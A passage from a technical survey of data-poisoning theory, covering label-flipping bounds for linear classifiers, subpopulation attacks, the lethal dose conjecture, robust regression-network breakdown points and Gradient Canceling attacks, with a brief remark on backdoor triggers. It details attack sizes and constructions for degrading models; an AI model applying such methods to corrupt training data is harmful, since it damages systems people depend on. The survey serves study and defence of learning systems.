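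Both ratios are needed to explain the results. The classes in Dogfish are further apart relative to their spread than those in MNIST 4–9, but the adversary has more room in Dogfish and does more damage. The evidence is a correlation across seven data sets, two of them nearly identical. For Adult, the ratios predict the increase only when calculated from correctly classified test points, as in this table. A better attack might also do more damage.

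Filtering out extreme points reduces the permitted width, but Enron remained vulnerable. A standard filter raised the ratio of class distance to permitted width from 0.01 to 0.11, yet the poisoned error rate fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The improvement was probably so small because the ratio of class distance to spread stayed at 1.18. Suya and colleagues add that the lethal dose conjecture, a general claim about poisoning limits, can be too pessimistic for attacks of this kind.

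### Changing labels to flip one prediction

An adversary may care about a single prediction, such as the decision on their own loan application, and may be able to change only training labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the number of labels this adversary has to change as the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the adversary wants.

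Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the smallest number of label changes needed to change a test point's classification is below a given threshold is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into poisoning. Vertex cover is the problem of choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every line between two points has a chosen point on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues turn each point into a training example with a negative label and each line into one with a positive label. They construct a test point that can become negative only if, for every line that keeps its label, at least one of its two ends changes label. The smallest number of label changes that makes the test point negative equals the size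 of the smallest cover.

This construction uses one feature for every point in the network, so the result does not rule out fast exact methods for data with two or three features.

For larger problems, they calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact number for each part, and add the results. For the upper bound, they add enough copies of the test point, with the desired label, to outnumber the training data. They then train a classifier and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong. This count is the upper bound because changing those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly.

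| Data set | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
| Emo, with features from a language model | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

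Even on the Emo text data, where the average upper and lower bounds are closest, they differ by a factor of almost four. On 11 of the 15 data sets, the average lower bound is below one label change, so it rules out almost nothing. The upper bounds can be informative for individual predictions. For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit all the labels and classify the digit as a 4.

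Even the exact number can be too low for an attack on a real learner, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the learner may pick another. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels counted in their upper bounds and retrained, the test point received the desired label in only 17% of cases on the digits and 33% on the census data.

The count can also be too high. If no line separates the clean classes, the definition counts every label that the final classifier fails to fit, including those of points that were already on the wrong side before any attack. Real learners tolerate such errors, so the adversary does not have to remove them. On the loan data, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the learner proposed an average of 42 label changes, compared with an upper bound of 3,548. But it found a solution for only 60% of the test points, and its changes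 produced the desired label in slightly under half of the retraining tests.

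## Why the size of a category and the difficulty of the task set the limit

Each bound so far applies only to a particular method. A bound for k-means, for example, does not carry over to a support vector machine. Two counting arguments, however, apply to any learner that meets a few assumptions. One limits the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate by the number of clean examples in a category. The other limits it by the number of clean examples the learner needs to predict accurately.

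### A subpopulation decided by its own majority

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider data that fall into k non-overlapping subpopulations. The learner knows which subpopulation each input belongs to, but not how common each subpopulation is or which of two labels it should get. The labels may be noisy, so members of the same subpopulation can have different labels.

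The theorem by Jagielski and colleagues covers learners that meet two conditions. The learner must label each subpopulation using only the training examples inside it, a property they call local dependence. It must also choose the label that makes the fewest errors on those examples. Such a learner gives every subpopulation its majority label.

The adversary picks the subpopulation with the fewest training examples and inserts a copy of each example with the opposite label. That subpopulation then has equal numbers of both labels, and the data don't show which half is genuine. One more insertion gives the false label a majority. A similar limit applies to clustering with fixed k, where a method cannot distinguish a cluster from an adversary's displaced copy of it.

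Since k subpopulations share n training examples, the smallest has at most n/k, so about n/k insertions are enough. Real subpopulations are rarely equal in size, so the smallest may be much smaller than n/k. If its share of the distribution is α, Jagielski and colleagues show that fewer than 2αn insertions are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2).

The paper's example has 1,000 training examples and five subpopulations, the rarest with a share of 0.01. The first bound gives 200 insertions. The second gives 20, which are enough with a probability above 99.3%. The usual form of the inequality behind the second bound has αn/3 in the exponent and would guarantee only 96.4%. The 99.3% figure is still correct, because the chance that this subpopulation has fewer than 20 members, and is therefore outnumbered by 20 opposite labels, is about 99.7%.

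An attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the labels are noisy. If seven of ten examples have one label and three have the other, inserting five examples with the minority label gives it a majority of eight to seven. An adversary who changes labels instead of adding examples has to change just over half of the members of a consistently labelled subpopulation. Each changed label counts as two changes, so the attack size is about the same as with insertions.

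The number of insertions needed to flip a subpopulation's label depends on the size of that subpopulation, however large the rest of the data set is. If a million examples fall into 10,000 subpopulations, at least one has 100 members or fewer, and about 100 insertions, or 0.01% of the data, can flip its label. For a subpopulation with a single training example, two insertions are enough.

Much depends on whether real learners are locally dependent. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Vitaly Feldman showed in 2020 that nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with very many parameters have this property, and he suspected that neural networks do too. Mingchen Li and colleagues proved it for certain wide, shallow networks, if there is not too much label noise. An ordinary linear classifier lacks it because it uses one boundary for all inputs, so examples outside the subpopulation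 help determine where that boundary lies.

The evidence for larger networks is mixed. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from the smallest subpopulation to all subpopulations, but the smallest groups in its experiments were hard to poison. Jagielski and colleagues found no subpopulation whose accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples for every clean one.

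The theorem also assumes that nobody checks the result. Someone with a carefully labelled validation set could notice that the model performs badly on one subpopulation, but only if they knew in advance which subpopulations to check.

Trimming is no substitute for such a check. Jagielski and colleagues made an artificial data set of three subpopulations with 20 examples each, added 30 poisoned examples to one of them and fitted a logistic regression. The poisoned examples pulled the fit towards the false label, so trimming dropped genuine examples and made the damage worse.

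Local dependence would also mean that some categories take very few poisoned examples to create. Suppose a learner treats all images with a small sticker in the corner as a separate subpopulation, and the clean data contain no such images. A single poisoned example is then the majority of that subpopulation. If the learner does not separate these images from the rest after one example, the adversary needs more.

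### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit for every reasonable learner, whether or not it is locally dependent. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, any learner trained on N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Harder tasks, which need a larger n, would therefore be easier to poison.

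The formal version concerns a single input x₀, whose most probable label is y₀.

- Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts y₀ for x₀ with a probability of at least τ, where τ is a constant such as 0.9.
- Then for every N and every plausible learner, an adversary can alter a training set of N clean examples so that the learner predicts y₀ with a probability of at most one divided by the number of labels. The expected attack size is at most c · N/n, for some constant c.

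The adversary knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples. The number n is the task's sample complexity, meaning how many examples the best possible learner needs, which may be far fewer than the learner in use needs. The definition of "plausible" varies slightly by task, but always requires that the learner's predictions depend on its training data. This excludes a learner that always answers "cat", which no poisoning could affect.

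Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are bad, a random sample of n examples will contain one bad example on average. A learner that needs at least n examples to learn the task will therefore have trouble getting a clean set.

The limit applies to one input at a time, so it can vary within a data set. Wang and colleagues point out that handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, which look more alike. If the conjecture is right, the 1s should withstand more poisoned examples.

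### Ten perfect clusters that only need names

Wang and colleagues work out the rule for a task they call bijection uncovering. The task has k equally common clusters and k labels, with a different label for each cluster. The learner can always tell which cluster an input belongs to, as if it had a perfect feature extractor, so it only has to learn which label goes with which cluster. A plausible learner treats the labels as interchangeable, so swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap its probabilities of predicting cat and dog for any picture.

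Suppose that k = 10 and x₀ is a picture of a cat. A learner that has seen one labelled cat knows the answer, and otherwise it can only guess among the labels it has not seen. Wang and colleagues prove that its accuracy after n examples is at most

1 − ½(1 − 2/k)ⁿ,

so the n needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k. For ten clusters and 90% accuracy, this formula requires at least eight examples. An exact calculation for the best learner, which guesses at random among the unseen labels, gives 16.

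Take a training set of N = 50,000, with about 5,000 examples in each cluster. If the learner predicts "cat" for x₀ more often than chance, it must predict some other label, say "dog", at most one time in ten, because the ten probabilities sum to 1. The adversary swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set. The learner now predicts "cat" only as often as it used to predict "dog", which is no better than chance.

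The swap changes about 2N/k labels, or 10,000. Wang and colleagues count each changed label once, but under their own definition of attack size each counts twice, for a total of 20,000. This factor of two does not affect the conjecture, because the conjecture does not specify the constant.

The adversary has to change both clusters. Adding only 5,001 cats labelled "dog" would fool a learner that follows the majority, but a learner that knows every cluster has its own name could still work out the truth, because the 5,000 real dogs are also labelled "dog". Removing all the cats would not work either, since "cat" would then be the only name left over.

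### Labels that a learner can only memorise

The second task, instance memorisation, has m different inputs with unrelated labels. A learner can be sure of a label only if it has seen that input, so n grows in proportion to m. The adversary removes every copy of x₀ from the training set, which takes N/m removals on average, and the learner has to guess the label of x₀.

With 10,000 inputs and N = 50,000, each input appears about five times, so five removals are enough. The table compares the two tasks, with n calculated for 90% accuracy.

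| Task (N = 50,000, ten labels) | Clean examples needed, n | N/n | Attack size in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ten perfect clusters | 16 | 3,125 | 20,000 |
| Memorising 10,000 unrelated inputs | about 22,000 | 2.3 | 5 |

The memorising task needs about 1,400 times as many clean examples, and the adversary needs 4,000 times fewer changes. The constant c is about 6.4 in one task and 2.2 in the other, so the rule gives the right scale for both. Most real tasks lie in between. An image classifier, for example, has to learn its features as well as the names, but similar images share information.

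### Replacing one distribution with another

A more general argument shows why learning and poisoning should depend on the same quantity. The total variation distance δ between two distributions, U and V, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. We can draw one example from each distribution jointly so that the two examples differ with probability δ.

Suppose x₀ has one label under U and another under V, so a learner has to tell the two distributions apart to label x₀ correctly. If we draw n such pairs, the chance that any of them differ is at most nδ. The probability that a yes-or-no test on n examples returns "yes" is therefore at most nδ higher under U than under V, so the test needs at least τ/δ examples to separate them by a margin of τ.

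The adversary can use the same pairs to replace each training example from U with its partner from V, which changes δN of the N examples on average. The result has exactly the distribution of a clean sample from V, so no learner can detect the change. If δ = 0.01, telling U from V by a margin of one half takes at least 50 clean examples, and turning 50,000 examples from U into a sample from V takes about 500 replacements.

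Wang and colleagues apply this to k equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction and an unknown centre. The correct label for x₀ is that of the nearest centre. Let d₁ and d₂ be its distances from the nearest and second-nearest centres. The adversary replaces examples of the second class so that its cloud moves towards x₀, until its centre is slightly closer than the first. This takes about ΔN/k replacements, where Δ is the total variation distance between two clouds whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart:

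Δ = erf( (d₂ − d₁) / (2√2) ).

Here erf is the error function, and Δ is the probability that a standard normal value lies within (d₂ − d₁)/2 of zero. (The printed formula omits the 2 before the root, which contradicts the lemma it comes from.) With 50,000 examples in ten classes, about 3,400 replacements are needed when d₂ − d₁ is 2, and about 200 when it is 0.1. The number of replacements never exceeds N/k, the size of one class.

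Wang and colleagues prove that n, the number of clean examples needed for learning, is at least on the order of k/Δ. They treat this lower limit as a match with the conjecture, which needs an upper limit on n. If n is much larger than k/Δ, then N/n is much smaller than the number of replacements their adversary uses. In bijection uncovering and instance memorisation, a learner that memorises what it has seen provides the upper limit. In the Gaussian task, n is larger than k/Δ when the two distances are nearly equal, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

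The conjecture is too pessimistic for inputs that are nearly tied between two classes. Suppose two classes have one feature, N = 50,000, and x₀ lies between the two centres, 0.1 closer to one than the other. The most efficient learner, which picks the class whose average is closer to x₀, needs about 660 clean examples to be right 90% of the time, so N/n is about 76. But a learner that uses class medians instead can withstand 800 replacements, an attack size of 1,600, and still be right more than 90% of the time. That attack size is over 20 times N/n. Each halving of the difference in distance doubles this ratio, as long as the training set is large enough, so no single constant c can cover all Gaussian tasks.

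The proofs establish the rule for the two tasks with a finite set of inputs, and the argument about pairs holds for any two distributions. The rule remains a conjecture for real data and neural networks, though one part of it has firmer support. A defence that trains the most data-efficient learner separately on different parts of the data, then combines the predictions by vote, can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned examples.

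### When the share of poison shrinks

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies how the number of changes a learner can tolerate grows with the size of the training set. The adversary knows the test input in advance and changes part of the training set to make the learner fail on it. The paper uses the PAC learning framework, in which a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, it is very likely to be nearly always right.

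Gao and colleagues find that learning is still possible if the adversary's budget grows more slowly than the number of examples the learner uses, and that the learner can also certify its predictions. If the budget grows in proportion to that number, the adversary can potentially drive the expected error rate to 100%. The adversary may prepare a different poisoned training set for each test input, so this figure does not mean that a single classifier gets everything wrong. In experiments with four kinds of learner, including nearest neighbours and convolutional networks, they also observed that methods with high ordinary accuracy might be more vulnerable to such attacks.

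An adversary limited to changing √N of N training examples can alter 1% of 10,000 examples but only 0.1% of a million. Under the lethal dose conjecture, a learner that needs n clean examples can tolerate poisoning of up to about 1/n of its training set. The adversary's √N changes fall below this limit of N/n once N exceeds n², so a learner that needs 1,000 clean examples would be safe with somewhat more than a million training examples, ignoring the conjecture's unknown constant.

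Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Saeed Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody that seems to contradict this. It shows that an adversary can succeed by replacing only on the order of √N examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the proof applies only when the adversary already has a non-negligible chance of success without replacing any.

Coin tosses show why √N changes can be enough under that condition. A fair coin tossed 10,000 times gives at most 4,950 heads about 16% of the time. If those results count as bad, an adversary who can change 150 tosses can make nearly every result bad, because about 98% of all results have at most 5,100 heads. The number of heads typically varies by about √N, so almost any sample is only a few multiples of √N changes away from an outcome that chance produces fairly often.

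The two results are compatible. If a learner fails by chance on one in ten clean training sets, an adversary can cause the same kind of failure with on the order of √N changes to a set of N examples. Once the training set is large enough that such failures are extremely rare, the √N result no longer applies.

### One poisoned set for a whole category

To destroy a category, an adversary has to make most of its inputs fail at once, but the conjecture covers only one input at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest extending it by calculating the lethal dose for each input and looking at the distribution of these doses across the data. Suya and colleagues, in their 2023 work on linear learners, object that this treats every test input as if it had its own poisoned training set, when an attack on overall accuracy has to use one set for all of them. Changes that make one input fail may not affect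 another, so the extended conjecture may overstate the harm.

How far the objection applies depends on whether the members of a category share their evidence. In bijection uncovering they do, so swapping two names makes the learner fail on every cat at once. In instance memorisation, each input has its own evidence. If 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over ten labels, each label has 1,000 inputs with about five copies each. Removing about five examples reduces the learner to guessing on a typical input, but doing the same for all 1,000 inputs takes about 5,000 removals, so the dose for a single input underestimates the dose for the category by a factor of 1,000.

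Suya and colleagues compare what defences can guarantee with what attacks have achieved on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, the voting defence that Wang and colleagues improved cannot guarantee any individual prediction once 250 training examples, or 0.5%, are poisoned. Applied to the whole test set, that limit would allow accuracy to fall to zero. Yet the best attack on overall accuracy that Suya and colleagues knew of, which used 3% poison against a network without that defence, lowered accuracy only from 95% to 81%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the guarantees end at 1% poison, while an attack with 3% lowered accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

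This gap does not refute the conjecture, because the guarantee is only a lower bound and a better attack may exist. Suya and colleagues doubt that any attack could bring CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison, because neural networks have so far been harder to poison than linear models, and some data sets seem hard to poison even with linear models.

They also note that an adversary who can only insert examples may be much weaker than the one in the conjecture. In instance memorisation with ten labels, for example, removing all five copies of an input leaves the learner guessing among all ten labels. Inserting five copies with one wrong label leaves it guessing between only two. Making all ten labels equally good candidates takes 45 insertions, five for each of the nine wrong labels.

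The sample complexity n also does not depend on where the adversary may place their examples. In tests on MNIST 1–7 with 3% poison, Suya and colleagues kept the clean images, and therefore n, the same while varying the range of pixel values allowed in the poisoned images. The error rate rose by 2.2 percentage points when values had to stay between 0 and 1, as in real images, by 3.1 points when the upper limit was 2, and by 4.4 points when it was 3.

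## Breakdown points for neural networks, and what carries over from clustering

Statisticians have begun to apply the breakdown point to neural networks. Their results mostly concern regression, where a network predicts a number, such as a price, instead of a label. They show which training methods allow bad examples to push a network's estimates to infinity. But a network can lose a category while all its estimates stay finite, so these results do not establish how many poisoned examples it takes to destroy one.

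### When the weights go to infinity

A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an intercept and applies a fixed activation function. In a regression network, the last layer outputs the sum itself, so a prediction can be any number. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss gives this direction and its steepness. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

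Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, defines the breakdown point as the smallest share of replaced training examples that can make the weights arbitrarily large at some epoch. Werner lets training continue without limit because many training procedures restrict the size of each step. The weights then stay finite after any fixed number of epochs, so even a fragile network would look robust if training stopped early.

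Suppose the adversary can change only the responses, the numbers the network is trained to predict. With squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so one huge false response produces a huge step in the output weights. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, the same as for the mean. A penalty on large weights doesn't help, because a large enough response outweighs any fixed penalty.

Werner claims the same result for methods that limit the gradient, such as the Huber loss, because the false response still contributes a gradient of constant size. But this argument leaves out the clean examples, whose gradients can offset that of the false response. Suppose five examples have the same input and the responses 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The network must give all five the same prediction, and under a Huber loss with a maximum slope of 1 the best prediction is 5. If an adversary replaces the 9 with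 a million, the best prediction is still 5, because the 9 already contributed the maximum gradient. The claim therefore cannot hold for every data set. It is more plausible when the inputs differ and the network is flexible enough to fit the false response without changing its other predictions.

Trimming raises the breakdown point. If each epoch uses only the h examples with the smallest gradients, Werner proves a breakdown point of

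(n − h + 1)/n,

which equals the ceiling for trimmed clustering with q = n − h. With 1,000 examples and h = 750, the adversary needs 251 false responses. The proof assumes that the false responses always have the largest gradients. In trimmed clustering this can fail, because the method may keep a tight group of bad points and drop genuine ones. Werner describes a similar failure for an adversary who can change responses during training. By keeping half the responses slightly above the network's current predictions, this adversary makes trimming discard the clean half, and the weights keep growing.

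False inputs are harder to analyse. The gradient of a first-layer weight is the input multiplied by an error term passed back from the later layers. One huge input can break the network unless the error term shrinks fast enough to compensate, which depends on the activation function and the starting weights. With the ReLU function, a unit outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the starting weights give the huge input a negative sum, that input doesn't change the unit's weights, but later updates may make the sum positive. Werner gives no general breakdown point for this case.

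### What happened in 15,552 configurations

Werner also trained networks on artificial data with 5, 20 or 50 input variables and 150, 500 or 1,000 training examples. The shallow networks had two hidden layers of ten units, and the deep ones had ten hidden layers of five. He replaced 10%, 25% or 40% of the training responses, input rows or individual table cells with values around 10, 100 or 1,000, but always kept the test data clean. He also varied the loss function, activation function and other settings, which gave 15,552 configurations, each with 100 data sets.

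As contamination increased, test errors generally grew and fewer training runs converged within the allowed epochs. The activation function mattered mainly for false inputs. The logistic function, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, kept their effect small, while the unbounded softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did not. Neither function protected against false responses.

Networks trained with squared error sometimes had test errors more than a million times those of networks trained with robust losses. Some of the squared-error networks nevertheless converged more often as contamination increased, especially deep networks with logistic activation. Werner attributes this to overfitting, with training stopping once the networks had fitted the outliers closely. Convergence therefore does not reliably show that a network has withstood contamination.

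The Huber loss and trimming of 25% or 50% worked best overall. Trimming 25% was not always enough against 25% contamination, though trimming 50% often was. Tukey's loss, which ignores points with very large errors, performed poorly even though it looks safer in theory. In some runs it ignored every example after one or two epochs, so training stopped before the network had learned anything.

Werner repeated the tests after rescaling all responses to lie between 0 and 1. An adversary who changes only the responses then cannot push the weights to infinity, but contamination still made the predictions considerably worse.

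### Training with β-divergence

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, define breakdown by the network's predictions instead of its weights. Training breaks down if the prediction at some training input, or the estimated spread σ of the noise, goes to infinity. Their method, rRNet, replaces squared error with a loss based on the β-divergence, a measure of how far the data are from the assumed model. For normally distributed noise, the loss is

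c · [ 1/√(1 + β) − (1 + β)/(βn) · Σᵢ exp(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²)) ] + 1/β,

where rᵢ is the difference between response i and its prediction, and c = (σ√(2π))^(−β). As β approaches zero, fitting the weights becomes ordinary least squares.

The exponential is 1 for an example the network fits perfectly and approaches 0 as the fit worsens. A response a million spreads from its prediction therefore adds hardly more to the loss than one ten spreads away. With β = 0.5, an example two spreads away has 37% of the influence on the weights that it would have under least squares, and one five spreads away has 0.2%.

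Ghosh and Jana's theorem gives a breakdown point of one half for every β above 0 and up to 1, and zero for least squares. It relies on these assumptions:

- The clean responses come from a network of the chosen design plus independent noise. The noise density must be log-concave, a class that includes the normal distribution.
- Two sets of weights that give the same predictions differ only by known symmetries, such as a reordering of the units.
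- The share of false responses is the same at every input.
- The false responses move off to infinity, leaving every bounded range.
- Their density does not become infinitely concentrated as they move.

The theorem assumes that the same share of responses is corrupted at every input, so it does not cover an adversary who concentrates on one kind of input, which is the natural way to destroy a small category. Someone who falsifies every response for 1% of the inputs corrupts only 1% of the data overall, but 100% of the responses at those inputs.

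The last assumption also appears too weak. All the listed conditions hold when β = 1, the clean noise has a spread of 1, and 40% of responses are false and lie around one distant value with a spread of 0.01. A network that fits the clean responses reaches a loss of about 0.92 at best, while one that predicts the distant value for every input, with σ near 0.035, reaches about 0.29. The network with the lowest loss therefore has predictions that go to infinity as the false responses do, even though those responses are a minority.

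The adversary gains by packing the false responses tightly, as with mixture models that have a fixed noise level. By the same calculation, if there were no limit on packing, any share of false responses above β/(1 + β)^(3/2) would be enough. That threshold is 35% for β = 1 and 27% for β = 0.5. Ghosh and Jana set a minimum spread, σ₀, but in their experiments it is 0.001, at most a tenth of the clean noise. A higher minimum would make this attack harder.

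The theorem also describes the network with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find. Ghosh and Jana prove only that their algorithm, which updates the weights and σ in turn, approaches stationary points, where the gradient is zero.

Ghosh and Jana ran simulations in which networks with 16 to 10,351 parameters learned seven known functions from 100 to 800 examples. They generated 1,000 data sets for each function and corrupted none, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. For one function, the noise in clean examples had a spread of 0.1, while the errors in corrupted examples were scattered around 2. They compared rRNet with least squares and six robust methods, including trimming and the Huber and Tukey losses, and also used real data. They report that rRNet gave more stable predictions than the existing robust methods in most settings. The corruption was random and never exceeded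 30%, so the simulations do not test worst-case corruption near 50%.

### A finite network can still lose a category

Neither breakdown point limits the loss of a category, even when applied to a classifier. Large weights can be harmless, as in a linear classifier. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and intercept by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged. Ghosh and Jana solve this problem for regression by defining breakdown in terms of predictions.

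It does not solve the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier's last layer has one set of weights for "bus" and another for "lorry". If poisoning swaps the two sets, the network gives the label "lorry" to every image it used to label "bus". All the weights are still finite, and their overall size does not change. The predicted probabilities also stay between 0 and 1, as they always do.

*rSDNet* (2026) uses influence functions to study robust training for neural classifiers. These functions measure the effect of a vanishingly small share of contamination. For false inputs, this effect is bounded only if the network's gradients are bounded. We cannot infer from such a bound what share of contamination would make the network mislabel every bus.

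### Which networks can poisoning produce?

One can also choose a damaged network first and ask how much poison it takes to produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a set of target weights reachable if some poisoned examples make the gradient at those weights zero:

g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0.

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients over the clean and poisoned examples, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. At the target weights, the total gradient from the poisoned examples must cancel the total from the clean ones, or training would move the weights away from the target.

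For logistic regression, this gives a simple threshold. Multiply each gradient by the target weights, component by component, and add up the results. For an example with margin t, meaning its score counted as positive when the label is right, the sum is −t/(1 + eᵗ). This is never below −0.278, a value it reaches when t is about 1.28. An example with a smaller margin has too small a score to contribute more, and one with a much larger margin has almost no gradient. If the clean examples contribute C on average, and C is positive, the poisoned ones can cancel it only if

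ε ≥ C/0.278.

If C is zero or negative, any positive share of poisoned examples is enough, provided the adversary can use arbitrarily distant inputs. With squared error, a single example's contribution is unlimited, so any positive share can produce any target, matching the zero breakdown point of least squares. Suya and colleagues' earlier lower bound for a chosen classifier was hard to calculate for logistic regression, but this one can be calculated without training.

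Lu and colleagues work through a case with three training examples, in which the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are labelled plus, minus and plus. The best fit has a slope of 0 and an intercept of ln 2, which gives every input a probability of 2/3 of being a plus. Suppose the adversary wants to double the intercept, which would raise this probability to 4/5. Then C is about 0.185, and the threshold is just under two poisoned examples for the three clean ones. As a check, adding two pluses at 0 gives four pluses and one minus, and the fitted probability becomes exactly 4/5.

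These two examples change no labels, since the classifier already called every input a plus. Halving the intercept wouldn't change any labels either, but C is then negative, so an arbitrarily small share of poisoned examples is enough. The threshold measures the share needed to produce particular weights, which can differ greatly between classifiers that assign the same labels.

Lu and colleagues point out that shrinking the target weights towards zero lowers the threshold towards zero without changing the labels the classifier assigns. An adversary who wants to destroy a category can therefore choose a linear classifier that mislabels it and shrink the weights until the threshold is as low as they like. So if inputs are unbounded, the threshold gives no minimum number of poisoned examples for destroying a category. This agrees with the earlier result that one distant point can break logistic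 regression.

### Networks above and below the threshold

In a neural network, the gradients of all the layers must cancel at once. Lu and colleagues apply their threshold only to the last layer, so reaching it is necessary for a network but may not be sufficient. The threshold is lower with more than two labels, because a single example can contribute more.

To test the threshold, they damaged a trained network's weights and used the damaged weights as the target. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from copies of randomly chosen clean examples and adjusts the inputs, but not the labels, until the gradients at the target cancel as nearly as possible. They then retrained a new network on the clean and poisoned data. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points. TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains small photographs.

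| Model and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss in the target | Threshold for ε | Loss at ε = 0.03 | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04 | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
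| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the threshold, the retrained networks lost nearly as much accuracy as their targets. To test what happens below the threshold, Lu and colleagues fixed ε at 1 on MNIST and tried targets with different thresholds. When the threshold was above 1, the gradient did not fall to zero, so the attack did not produce the target.

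The thresholds in the table come from the two-label formula, which Lu and colleagues found to be the better predictor. The threshold they prove for more than two labels is about four times lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times lower on TinyImageNet. For ResNet-18, the proven threshold is therefore about 0.3 poisoned examples per clean one, rather than 1.29.

An attack can do damage without reaching its target. With ε = 0.03, far below any of these thresholds, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points, almost two thirds of what it would have lost at its target weights. Smaller target weights reduced the amount of poison needed, as the theory predicts. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights of the convolutional network, its threshold fell from 0.98 to 0.42, and the loss at ε = 0.03 rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

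These poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the normal range. Restricting them to the range of the clean images reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss at ε = 0.03 from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Replacing clean examples instead of adding to them made little difference (9.62 points, compared with 9.55), though Lu and colleagues chose the examples to remove at random. All these figures are for overall accuracy, so they do not show whether any single category disappeared.

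### Fixed labels and flexible features

The clustering theorems address when a particular group disappears, which these network results leave open. No theorem connects the two settings, so the comparison that follows is an inference from their assumptions.

The main attack on clustering with fixed k does not carry over directly to neural network classifiers, although their output layers similarly have a fixed list of labels. In k-means, a distant point can take a centre away from the clean data and force two groups to merge, since nothing ties a centre to a particular group. In a classifier, each poisoned example has to carry one of the existing labels, and clean examples of buses still carry the label "bus", so two classes do not have to merge to make room for an outlier.

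The hidden layers are more like clustering with an estimated k, where a new cluster can form without destroying an old one. Suppose all the clean inputs to a ReLU network lie between 0 and 12, and one unit computes max(0, x − 20). That unit outputs 0 for every clean input and 6 for an outlier at 26. Training can then give the outlier any prediction by changing the weight on this unit's output, without affecting predictions for the clean inputs. A backdoor could work similarly, with units that respond only to the trigger.

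Hennig's guarantee for estimated k, however, depends on the known penalty that BIC adds for each new cluster, and network training has no such penalty for a new distinction. The closest equivalent is a penalty on large weights, but this penalty is smaller when the network fits a more distant outlier, because the unit's output grows with distance and its outgoing weight can be smaller. A network also has a limited number of units. Many scattered outliers might use up the spare ones, as they use up spare clusters when the analyst sets a maximum number of clusters.

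| Result for clustering | What it relies on | What differs in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One distant point destroys a cluster when k is fixed | The best possible fit, unlimited distances, centres that can move to any group | Training may miss the best fit, inputs often have a limited range, and labels tie the outputs to the classes |
| k-means resists small added sets | A limit on all distances, well-separated clusters | A limit on pixel values does not fix the distances between learned features |
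| Trimming q points protects against q replacements | The best possible fit, clusters that are large and well separated | Poisoning can change the separation |
| Clusters survive g additions when k is estimated | The best possible fit, a known price per cluster, as many clusters as needed | Distinctions have no fixed price, and the number of units is limited |
| An adversary can destroy a cluster by replacing all its members | Nothing beyond the power to replace them | The same limit applies if the network learns the category only from these data |

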